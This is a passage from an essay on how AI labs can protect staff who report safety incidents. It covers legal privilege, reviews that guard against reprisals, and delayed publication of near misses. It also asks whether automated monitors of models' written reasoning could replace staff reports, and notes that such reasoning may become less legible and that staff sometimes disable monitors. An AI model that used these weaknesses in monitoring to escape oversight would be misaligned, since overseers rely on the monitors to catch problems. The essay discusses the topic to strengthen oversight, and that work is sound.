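A lab can reduce the risk by keeping reports factual and storing names separately. It can't simply destroy the originals as NASA does, because a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records. Lawmakers can do more. A 2005 federal law keeps much of what American hospitals send to registered patient safety organisations out of court, and AI labs would need a similar law for comparable protection. Regulators can also show restraint. The EPA encourages self-policing partly by promising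 not to routinely request companies' audit reports.

Until such protection exists, a lab should tell staff plainly that a court might see their reports. An engineer who learns this only from a lawyer will doubt the lab's other promises. The lab can still promise not to use a report against the engineer who filed it, and for most staff the employer is a more immediate worry than a court.

### When everyone knows who reported

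Anonymity offers the engineer little protection in such a small team. Wei and Heim add that people fear reprisals even in anonymous systems, and that anonymous reports make it harder to ask follow-up questions.

The lab should therefore rely on limiting what managers can do with a report. For a year after a self-report, for example, the independent office could review any dismissal, demotion or poor appraisal of the reporter before it takes effect. Managers could still take these steps, but they would have to justify them with evidence that did not come from the report. The review would also catch some of the milder reprisals that staff worry about, although it could hardly detect coldness from a colleague.

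To protect people better when it shares the lessons, the lab could wait a few months, publish several teams' near misses together, and change details that don't matter. It has to warn about the open route right away, but it needn't say how anybody found it.

### Will monitors replace staff reports?

OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert from the programs that monitor its models' written reasoning. Such alerts can arrive in minutes. If these systems work well, a lab will depend less on reports from staff, who may stay silent to protect their careers.

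Better monitoring also means that a smaller reduction in penalty is enough to get people to confess, because their violations are more likely to be discovered anyway. A lab with good monitors can therefore be stricter about violations without losing reports.

But these monitors depend on models writing down their reasoning in a form people can follow, and Korbak and colleagues warn that this is becoming less reliable. Monitors also miss much of what staff know. A program can record that someone restarted a run without approval, but may not record that the approver never answers on Friday evenings, or that half the team switches the monitor off because it is slow. A lab should set off an alarm whenever anyone disables a monitor, and still reduce the penalty for the person who explains why they did it.
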